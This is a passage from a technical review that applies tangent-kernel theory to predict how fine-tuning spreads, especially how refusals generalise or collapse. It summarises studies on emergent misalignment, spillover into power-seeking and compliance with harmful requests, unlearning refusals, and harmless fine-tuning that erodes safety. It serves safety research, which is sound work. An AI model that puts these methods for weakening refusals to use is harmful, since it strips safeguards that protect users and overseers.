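where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations entering the matrix for the two prompts, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the gradients of the model's output with respect to the matrix's output. Suppose we ignore the second factor and give all $n$ training examples the same weight. The total effect on prompt $x$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_i h\cdot h_i = n\,h\cdot\bar h,$$

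where $\bar h$ is the average training activation. Cosine similarity to $\bar h$ is this quantity with the lengths of the activations removed.

Activation distance is therefore a crude kernel prediction that takes far less computation because it needs no gradients. But it omits the factor $\delta\cdot\delta'$, which can reverse the effect of training. Suppose two prompts are equally distant from a training example, each with an activation similarity of 0.8. If $\delta\cdot\delta'$ is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, training raises the margin on the first by 0.4 units and lowers it on the second by the same amount. Activation distance also ignores the starting margin and the correction for overlapping training examples. And if the training data form two separate clusters, their average can be far from every prompt in either cluster.

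Scaling activation vectors to the same length before measuring the distance between them can help. For Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance without this scaling gave a correlation with the opposite sign, because it mostly tracked the vectors' lengths.

Distance failed to predict how harmful the replies were when prompts differed only in wording. Li and colleagues either paraphrased eight questions or appended random tokens to them, which changed the harmfulness of the replies considerably. Across three models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. This is a serious limitation for predicting refusal, because changing a prompt's tense can be enough to get a harmful answer.

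They had more success with a direction fitted by ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They used the original model's activations to predict the harmfulness scores of the 822 user requests, and the resulting direction correlated with the effects of the new wordings at 0.33 to 0.75. Ridge regression on activations is a form of kernel regression, with the inner product of activations as the kernel. Fitting the direction requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer cannot use this method before training.

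### Scores predicted from earlier activations

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also fitted a predictor to activations from before fine-tuning. They described each prompt by how strongly its activation pointed along 150 random directions. They then used lasso regression, which discards the less useful inputs, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's replies would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. In the best case, its typical error was 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 when predicting the average for every question.

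Each score in these results is for a single question, averaged over at least 50 replies. However, the predictor may partly learn which questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the assistant built from it. The pretrained model's own harmlessness scores also had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the misaligned models on the larger question sets.

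They also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for training and test prompts, which bears more directly on the kernel account. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they changed. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the changes matched, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Similar activations therefore lead to similar internal changes, at least in the middle of the network, but this does not show how the replies change.

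### From learning in one domain to transfer in another

A developer can also predict how often a behaviour will appear in other domains by measuring how strongly the model learned it in the training domain. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively (sycophancy). They varied settings such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the length of training, then measured how often each model showed the behaviour inside and outside the training domain.

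The two rates followed a nearly straight line after a probit transform. The probit of a rate $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}).$$

For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the line explained 97% of the variation across all five models.

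The kernel account gives a possible reason for the line. Suppose the margins in each domain follow a normal distribution, and a reply shows the behaviour when its margin is positive. Training raises the average margin by $t$ in the training domain and by $st$ in the new one, where $s$ depends on kernel similarity. If the starting averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ stay constant, the two probits are

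$$\frac{\mu_1+t}{\sigma_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\mu_2+st}{\sigma_2}.$$

As $t$ grows, these trace a straight line with slope $s\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. Longer training increases $t$ and moves the model along the line. To change the slope, the developer has to change the kernel or the spread of the margins.

The experiments with unsafe advice fit this explanation. On Qwen2.5-14B, neither changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, nor using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning altered the slopes by more than 0.13. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that different learning-rate schedules did not separate learning from transfer. On 320 questions about harm, when one run had both a lower training loss and a better harmlessness score than another, the scores differed by only about 2 points out of 100.

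Restricting training to three consecutive layers changed the slope. For transfer from medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains. This also fits the explanation, because training fewer layers changes the kernel. The relation still held, though the fit was often looser, so a model trained this way still transfers some of its behaviour.

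A lower slope reduces transfer only once the model has learned the behaviour well. If both lines had an intercept of −1, a training-domain rate of 97.7% would correspond to 60% in the new domain with the steeper line and 40% with the shallower one. At a training-domain rate of 16%, the new-domain rates would be 5% and 9%, so the shallower line would give more transfer.

For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The rates in new domains were close to those in the training domain in every case. Nobody has tested whether refusal behaves more like unsafe advice or sycophancy.

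The line also predicts less well for models outside the fit. When the researchers left out one model and predicted its transfer from the others, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. For transfer from sports to medical advice, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer can fit a line for a domain only after measuring transfer to it, so the method cannot identify a new domain where the behaviour will appear.

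### Spillover between 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover between 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. They strengthened each trait in turn and measured how all the others changed, which gives a 24 by 24 table for each combination of model and method.

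The four methods were an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though only Qwen3.5-9B was tested with all four methods. On average, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended trait.

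These are the rank correlations between several predictors and the spillover from fine-tuning:

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models for the same trait | 0.71 |
| Asking for the trait in the system prompt | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
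| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The first predictor's success suggests that a developer could test a dataset on a small model before training a large one. But that success may reflect the data more than any similarity between the models, because all three trained on the same examples. An example of one trait usually contains hints of others. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two explanations, and they ran each combination only once.

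A system prompt needs no training, so its correlation of 0.58 with fine-tuning is useful. But it failed to make either assistant model comply with harmful requests, so it could not show what strengthening compliance would do. Examples in the prompt predicted the effects of fine-tuning well on the base model (0.67) but poorly on Qwen3.5-9B (0.16).

The third predictor does not depend on which trait the researchers were training. It works because fine-tuning moved each model in a characteristic direction, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. For Qwen3.5-9B, the drift across traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to undo part of the earlier training that made the model an assistant. On average, it increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 standard deviations, while training on neutral data increased it by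 0.15. This could contribute to the loss of refusals when developers fine-tune a safe model on ordinary instructions.

Some of the spillover onto compliance was larger and hard to predict. Training the models to be cooperative raised compliance by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, although the prediction from human psychology was that it would fall. Training them to like taking risks raised compliance by 0.65 standard deviations.

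The simplest kernel account does not easily explain the weak correlation for the opposite direction. Kernel similarity is symmetric under plain gradient descent, so if training for power-seeking increases spitefulness, training for spitefulness should increase power-seeking. Adam can break this symmetry, and so can drift, because drift depends only on the trait measured. With reinforcement learning, the correlation for the opposite direction was 0.56, so symmetry also depends on the training method.

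### A lower bound on spillover

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their theorem covers gradient descent with squared loss that starts from a pretrained model and stays close enough to that model's linear expansion that curvature has little effect.

For simplicity, take a model with one output, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of that output on prompt $x$. The fine-tuning tangent space $T$ is the set of all weight changes that we can build by adding up multiples of the gradients at the training examples. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is given by

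$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v\in T,\ \lVert v\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[(g(x)\cdot v)^2\big],$$

where the average is over the evaluation prompts. Geometrically, $T$ contains the directions in which training can move the weights, and $\gamma$ measures how much the evaluation outputs change when the weights move one unit in the direction that affects them least. If $\gamma$ is positive, the model cannot move in any of these directions without changing its other outputs.

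The theorem states that

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_0(x))^2\big] \ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the list of the model's errors on the training examples before fine-tuning, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that the training outputs can change per unit of weight movement, and $c$ is a constant. To correct errors of total size $\lVert r\rVert$, the weights must move by at least roughly $\lVert r\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$. Gradient descent keeps this movement almost entirely inside $T$, where each unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by a root-mean-square amount of at least $\gamma$.

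Suppose a linear model has three weights, and the gradient on its only training example is (1, 0, 0). The gradients on two evaluation prompts are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), so $\gamma = 0.6$. If training increases the first weight by 4, the training output rises by 4 and both evaluation outputs rise by 2.4.

If a second training example is added with gradient (0, 0, 1), which has nothing in common with the evaluation prompts, both evaluation outputs still rise by 2.4. But $\gamma$ falls to zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover. Awasthi and colleagues note that the bound weakens as the training set grows. With one output per prompt, the bound is always zero if there are fewer evaluation prompts than independent training gradients. For 2,000 refusal examples with independent gradients, the theorem would therefore not guarantee any spillover to a benchmark of 250 prompts.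 The theorem also covers only the average squared change, so it can't be used to determine which prompts are affected or whether refusals become more or less likely.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on small networks with artificial data, including one with a single attention layer. Spillover increased as the training and evaluation inputs shared more directions. In another test, they increased the spread of the evaluation inputs without changing their average. This moved the inputs further from the training data, yet spillover grew. In a linear model, this happens because the gradient is the input itself, so larger inputs produce larger changes. Li and colleagues had the same problem with straight-line distance in Gemma.

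A penalty on weight changes made them smaller, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was high. This agrees with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, since regularisation in their experiments mostly weakened the behaviour in the training domain too.

### Unlearning refusal in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tested transfer directly by removing refusals. They collected a model's own refusals in one domain and trained the model against them with negative preference optimisation, which resembles DPO with only a rejected response. This makes the refusals less likely without showing the model any harmful answers.

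They did this for cybersecurity and for a category they call safety, then measured refusals in seven domains. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused, with the domain used for unlearning in bold.

| Test domain | Mistral-7B: before | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Cybersecurity unlearned | Safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
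| Cybersecurity | 67 | **6** | 10 | 93 | **10** | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | **37** | 98 | 91 | **18** |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had little effect on most other domains, apart from safety in Mistral, while unlearning safety refusals affected almost every domain. In Mistral, unlearning safety refusals reduced refusals about cybersecurity and bias by 57 percentage points, as much as those about safety. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 52% to 11% in Qwen and from 42% to 35% in Mistral. Kasliwal and colleagues found that added refusals spread from one category to others, and the kernel account predicts that the effect of removing refusals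 spreads in the same way.

To see whether they could have predicted this, Mushtaq and colleagues examined activations in the fifth layer before unlearning, because earlier work suggested that the early-middle layers begin to determine whether a model refuses. They computed the main direction of the activations for each of the two domains, then measured its cosine similarity to activations on prompts from the other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety direction was similar to prompts from every domain. Both patterns match the losses of refusal after unlearning.

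The match is suggestive, but it rests on two interventions in one model, and the paper reports no correlation coefficient for it. The safety prompts came from four general benchmarks, so they may simply have covered more topics than the cybersecurity prompts. That alone could explain both the broad similarity and the broad loss. Similarity also doesn't explain why Mistral's refusals of toxic prompts barely fell after safety unlearning. Those prompts may have started with much higher refusal margins.

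Adding refusals from the other domains to the training data reduced the spread of safety unlearning to those domains. With these examples, Mistral refused 70% of cybersecurity prompts after unlearning, compared with 10% without them, and 57% of bias prompts, compared with 40%. Harmless examples similarly limit the spread of refusals in refusal training.

### Comparing the predictors

The correlations below are not directly comparable, because some are computed from averages over groups of prompts and others from pairs of traits or single questions. Only two studies, Hunter et al. and Mushtaq et al., include refusal as a separate outcome, and both mainly show how models lose refusals. The closest test for gains in refusal is Chen et al.'s one-step gradient prediction, which correlated positively but weakly with the actual changes.

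| Predictor | What it measures | When it is available | Strength of the result | Tested on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance (Li and colleagues) | Distance from a prompt to the average training prompt | Before training | Rank correlation of −0.73 for grouped prompts; close to zero for rewordings | No |
| Fitted activation model (Zhang and colleagues) | Activations from before fine-tuning, fitted to later scores | After training and scoring some prompts | $R^2$ of 0.22 to 0.52 | No, only harmlessness |
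| Probit line (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Frequency of the behaviour in the training domain | During training, with a line fitted on other models | Median $R^2$ on new models of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy | No |
| Trials on other models (Hunter and colleagues) | Spillover from the same data | Before training the target model | Rank correlation of 0.71 | As one of 24 traits |
| System prompt (Hunter and colleagues) | Spillover from an instruction | Before training | Rank correlation of 0.58 | As one of 24 traits |
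| Drift (Hunter and colleagues) | Average effect of other fine-tuning runs | After other runs on the same model | Rank correlation of 0.58 | As one of 24 traits |
| Tangent-space overlap (Awasthi and colleagues) | Shared gradient directions | Before training | A proven lower bound, with tests only on small models | No |
| Early-layer similarity (Mushtaq and colleagues) | Similarity between domains in layer 5 | Before training | A matching pattern in one model, without a coefficient | Yes, for the loss of refusals |

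## When kernel predictions fail for real models

Most of the predictors compared above only approximate a kernel, so their errors do not show whether the theory is wrong. To test the theory, a researcher has to compute the kernel before refusal training, predict the margin on each unseen prompt, and compare these predictions with the margins after training. When a model answers a harmful request, this comparison shows whether the theory failed or correctly predicted that refusal would transfer poorly to that request.

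Suppose every margin starts at −2 and training raises the margin on one harmful request to +2. For a version of the request in a cipher, with similarity 0.1, the kernel formula predicts a margin of −1.6. If the model answers that version and the measured margin is about −1.6, the theory was right. In that case, the kernel stayed fixed but does not capture the harm the two versions share, so the developer needs safety data closer to the cipher.

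A rewording with similarity 0.9 has a predicted margin of +1.6. If its measured margin is −1, the kernel may have changed during training, or another assumption may have failed, as in Chen and colleagues' one-step test, where predicted and actual changes correlated only weakly.

The theory therefore doesn't require unseen prompts to resemble the training data, although a developer needs that resemblance for refusals to spread. Predictions for distant prompts are still less reliable in practice, because errors from curvature matter more when the predicted change is small. An error of 0.5 can reverse the direction of a predicted change of 0.4 but hardly matters for a predicted change of 3.6.

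### Lazy training and feature learning

Training is lazy when the weights move so little that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant. In feature learning, the kernel changes along with the network's internal representations.

In a model with two weights, the tangent kernel can change a lot during training or stay nearly fixed, depending on the output multiplier $\alpha$. Let the output be $F=\alpha(uv-1)x$, with $u=v=1$ at the start, so the kernel is $\alpha^2(u^2+v^2)\,xx'$. Suppose training raises the output from 0 to 4 at $x=1$. With $\alpha=1$, the product $uv$ must reach 5, so both weights grow to about 2.24 and the kernel becomes five times as large. With $\alpha=100$, a smaller weight change produces the same output, so $uv$ only has to reach 1.04 and the kernel grows by 4%.

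*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) varied this multiplier in deep networks of different widths $h$. Whether training was lazy depended on $\sqrt{h}\,\alpha$, so a network 100 times narrower needs a multiplier 10 times larger to be equally lazy. When $\sqrt{h}\,\alpha$ was large enough, the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at the start of training. Even in the feature-learning regime, training was linear for an initial period proportional to $\sqrt{h}\,\alpha$, before the kernel changed substantially.

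In these tests, fully connected networks generally had lower errors with lazy training, while convolutional networks trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, did better with feature learning. All of these networks started from random weights, so we can't infer from the results how long a pretrained language model stays close to its initial kernel.

### Why a random kernel cannot explain transfer

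In the standard theory, training changes each hidden unit by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the network's width. In the infinite-width limit, individual units therefore don't change, although their combined effect on the output remains finite. A unit that detects harmful requests would have to exist in the random network before training, which is very unlikely for such a complicated concept. The Gaussian process limit has the same problem, because conditioning on the training examples does not change the distribution of functions that the hidden units compute.

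If the kernel stayed exactly as it was in the random network, pretraining would make a request and its translation no more similar under the kernel, which is implausible. Pretraining could then influence later refusals only through the starting function $f_0$.

The starting function can carry some knowledge into a new task, but only if the old and new outputs agree. Suppose a pretrained network outputs +2 on prompts A and B because both have some property, and their similarity is 0.5. If the new task requires +2 on both, the network is already correct. If it requires −2 on both, training on A alone moves the output on B to 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, whereas a network that started from zero would reach −1. The pretrained network does worse even though it had learned the relevant property. With feature learning, pretraining could have made A and B more similar, which would help with either target.

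Defenders of the kernel view have replied that a random network might contain more useful features than we expect, since some experiments have found untrained subnetworks that perform about as well as a trained network. But a very wide network averages over all its features, so a rare useful one has little influence. Defenders also reply that a concept may be spread over many units, and a combination of units can change even if no single unit does. Some combinations do change, including those that feed the output, but the kernel stays constant. Later training on one prompt therefore still affects other prompts as it would have in the random network.

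Yang and Hu tested the argument in 2021 by learning numerical representations of words. With the infinite-width tangent kernel, the representations stayed random and scored close to zero on word analogies. Representations from a different infinite-width limit, one that allows feature learning, scored much higher.

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) object that Yang and Hu's result depends on one hidden layer, no nonlinear activation and word codes that have nothing in common. They trained a network with two hidden layers and ReLU activations on part of the same text collection. At a width of 10,000, the activations of the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9, although no single unit moved by more than about 0.10 on average. At a width of 30,000, these figures were 10.6 and 0.14. They conclude that a strict division between lazy training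 and feature learning is too simple.

However, the total distance is a weak measure of feature learning. If each of $h$ units moves by $1/\sqrt{h}$, the squared movements add up to 1 at any width, but the squared length of the whole activation grows in proportion to $h$. The change relative to the activation's length therefore shrinks to zero as width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of two inputs' activations changes during training, but they give no lower bound on the change. The largest single-unit movement was greater at the larger of the two widths, so the experiment doesn't show the predicted decrease in each unit's movement as width grows.

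None of this counts against the empirical kernel of a pretrained model, because researchers compute that kernel after pretraining has formed the features. The kernel could still change during fine-tuning.

### What a learned kernel can and cannot do

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) measured how fast test error falls for networks and their kernels as the training set grows. On images of dogs and horses, the error was roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for its empirical kernel at random initialisation. Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the empirical kernel.

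The network's exponent remained higher than the infinite-width kernel's with different learning rates, without momentum, and at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels. With a fixed set of 4,000 images, widening the network first reduced its error, but widening it further raised the error towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

Vyas and colleagues then computed the empirical kernel at the end of training. When fitted to the same images, it performed about as well as the network, so the change in the kernel accounted for the network's advantage. But freezing the improved kernels from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images did not preserve the fast learning curve, and the exponent was only about 0.10.

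Vyas and colleagues also fitted kernels to only 500 images and found that accuracy kept improving as the network that supplied the kernel trained on more images, from 500 up to about a million. This setup is closer to refusal training, which also fits a small dataset with features learned from a much larger one. The comparison is imperfect because they used the same task at both stages, while pretraining and refusal training have different objectives.

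In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues studied the kernels of networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors. They took the kernel from one such network, reset the output to zero, and trained a new classifier on unaltered images with the kernel fixed. The new classifier got 55.5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 51.8% for the original network. Its resistance to the alterations must have come from the kernel, since it was trained only on unaltered images.

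The same procedure with an ordinary network's kernel reached 41.4%, though results varied widely between runs. The ordinary network itself got almost none of the altered images right. A network can therefore have features that support robust behaviour without using them in its output. Chat models that represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway may be similar.

The two 2022 studies measured changes in the kernel differently, and they seem to disagree about when it stops changing. Loo and colleagues measured the angle between kernels and found that the kernel was close to its final form after 30 of 100 epochs (passes through the data). Vyas and colleagues measured the test error of a classifier built from each kernel. They found that the kernel barely changed in the first half epoch, then improved at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale through most of training. A small change of angle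 can still improve the classifier considerably.

The amount of change is also a poor guide to whether the change helps. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measure the benefit of feature learning as the kernel's test error minus the network's. On artificial functions built up in steps, this benefit became very large after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 examples.

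They then compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to generalise. On CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel did not distinguish the two. On the artificial functions it did, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by 100, though the test error was largely unaffected. A large change in the kernel during refusal training would therefore make the initial kernel's predictions doubtful, but wouldn't show whether the refusals generalise well.

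### Loss, optimiser and length of the reply

The log-probability loss sets no target margin, so the prediction for an unseen prompt depends on when the developer stops training. In a simple case, the only possible responses are a refusal and one compliant answer, and the kernel value is 1. The margin $m$ on the training prompt then grows at the rate $1/(1+e^m)$. Starting from −2, the margin takes about 11 units of time to reach +2 and about 60 to reach +4, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues. Longer training also gives the kernel more time to change.

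The sign kernel, which can reverse the plain kernel's predictions, approximates Adam only early in training. If Adam's running estimates of gradient size later change slowly, and we ignore momentum, training follows

$$k_D(x,x')=\nabla_\theta m(x)\cdot D\,\nabla_\theta m(x'),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of Adam's scale factors. A developer can save these factors during training and include them in the kernel. At the start of a run they change quickly, so one fixed $D$ is least accurate there.

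The refusal margin compares only two fixed strings, so the kernel can predict it correctly and still be wrong about whether the model refuses. Suppose training raises the margin between a refusal and one compliant answer from −2 to +2, as the kernel predicted. The refusal is then about seven times as likely as that answer. But if 20 other compliant answers are each as likely as the first, the model still complies about 74% of the time.

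### How curvature can weaken refusals

When fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, the simplest kernel explanation is that the new data's gradients overlap with those of the refusal margin. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that refusals can weaken even when there is no overlap at the start, because the gradients change direction during training.

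A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, shows how a kernel prediction can fail. The refusal margin on a harmful prompt is $m=3-10b$. A harmless task trains the model to increase another output, $f=a+ab$. At the start, the gradient of $f$ is (1, 0) and that of the margin is (0, −10). Their inner product is zero, so a fixed kernel predicts no change in refusal.

As $a$ grows, however, increasing $b$ also becomes a way to increase $f$. Following the gradient for time $t$ gives $a=\sinh t$ and $b=\cosh t-1$, which is about $t^2/2$ for small $t$:

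| Time | $a$ | $b$ | Kernel between task and harmful prompt | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −5.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.54 | −11.8 | −2.4 |

The margin hardly moves at first, then falls until the model is more likely to comply than to refuse. The one-step formula stays accurate for small steps if we recompute the kernel at each step, and only the prediction from the initial kernel fails.

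Springer and colleagues prove a general version. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a small weight change in each direction. They compute it for safety data and take its leading eigenvectors as the safety-relevant directions. Let $P$ be the projection onto these directions and $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The theorem has three conditions:

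- Nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions.
- The initial gradient is almost orthogonal to those directions, so that $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
- The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds, so that $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

For a short time after training begins, the weights $\theta(t)$ then satisfy

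$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta_0)\rVert \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3).$$

The safety loss grows with the square of this distance, so early in training its lower bound is proportional to $t^4$ if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Doubling the training time would then multiply this bound by 16.

The fourth power depends on defining safety as the average log-probability of ideal responses and assuming that the model starts at the exact optimum, where small movements have no first-order effect. A refusal margin normally has a slope, so it falls in proportion to $t^2$ in the example. Curvature could also push the margin up. If the margin were $3+10b$, the same harmless task would strengthen refusal.

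Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety structurally inevitable under these conditions, but the guarantee is limited. The lower bound becomes positive only after about $t=2\varepsilon/\gamma$, and the theorem covers an unspecified short period that may end before then. It is also unknown whether a real model meets the third condition, because measuring $\gamma$ would take too much computation. They did confirm that the sensitivity is concentrated, using gradients from 100 safe responses, but some concentration was unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

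### How well the overlap score works

Instead of measuring $\gamma$, Springer and colleagues tested an overlap score,

$$\text{OS}=\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the weight change from fine-tuning, compressed by random projection to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A judge model then rated the replies to 520 harmful AdvBench prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the average ratings:

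| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
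| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trained, the two advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the first three datasets had much lower scores. The 100 selected instructions made both models much more harmful, but the score did not clearly separate them from harmless data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

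A low score doesn't guarantee safety either. The maths problems scored low, yet Qwen's harmfulness after training on them was 3.42, close to its 3.78 after risky financial advice. The score also grows with the square of the weight change, so a run that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction scores four times as high. Some of the gap in scores between datasets may just reflect how far each one moved the weights.

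Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, which is possible because computing it requires no harmful test prompts. But it requires the finished weight change, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first. The score also can't show whether curvature caused the overlap, since gradients that overlapped from the beginning would produce a high score too.

Results with selected harmless instructions support an explanation based on overlapping gradients. The selection method, developed by earlier researchers, picks harmless examples whose gradients match those of harmful ones. When all weights were trained, these instructions raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random instructions from the same collection.

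*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) proposes another explanation that doesn't need curvature. It attributes the loss of safety to the direction in which fine-tuning changes behaviour, from initial restraint towards ordinary answering, rather than to the content of the instructions. This fits the error term in the one-step formula. If a harmless instruction starts with a refusal margin of +2, training the model to answer it produces an error of 0.88. At a margin of −6, the error is only 0.0025, so training on the first instruction initially pushes the model about 350 times as hard towards compliance. Models trained with refusals as targets instead gave no harmful answers, but they did not refuse selectively.

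Curvature and initial overlap could both contribute. A researcher could separate them by recording the inner product of the task gradient and the margin gradient throughout training. The inner product should be negative from the first step if initial overlap is the cause, but should start near zero and become increasingly negative if curvature is, as in the two-weight example.

### Checking the assumptions on a given model

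According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction. The cosine similarity between the kernel matrix before and during training was above 0.99. The paper argues that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features and can therefore still be approximated with the initial kernel.

Such a high cosine can hide a change that matters for refusal. Suppose "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" have similarity 0.9 before training and 0.99 later, and each prompt has similarity 1 to itself. The cosine between the two kernel matrices is 0.999, but the smaller eigenvalue has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, so learning to tell the prompts apart takes ten times as long. A developer should therefore also check individual pairs of prompts and small eigenvalues.

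The assumptions call for different checks:

| Assumption | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Very large width | Train the model's linear expansion on the same data | The margins on held-out prompts differ from the real model's |
| Small weight movement | Recompute the kernel on the same prompts at several checkpoints | Similarities or small eigenvalues change substantially |
| Random initial weights | Compare kernels from the pretrained model and a random copy | They rank the unseen prompts differently |
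| Squared loss | Add up one-step predictions with the actual loss | The result differs from kernel regression |
| Plain gradient descent | Train copies with plain gradient descent and with Adam to the same training loss | Margins on unseen prompts change by different amounts |
| One output | Sample about 20 replies per prompt | The refusal rate does not follow the margin |
| Unseen prompts near the training data | Compute each prompt's similarity to the training prompts | The predicted change is smaller than the usual error |

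Some of these problems have straightforward remedies. A developer can replace the random kernel with the pretrained model's own, and use the real loss and optimiser in step-by-step predictions. If the weights move too far, the developer can shorten training or add a penalty like the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use to encourage lazy training. Limiting weight movement doesn't help when a prompt lacks similarity to the training data, because a constant kernel would preserve that lack of similarity.

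In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) extend tangent kernel theory to attention-based models with pretrained weights. They find that the convergence rate depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, and use this to explain why a few passes over the data are often enough for fine-tuning.

### Theories that allow features to change

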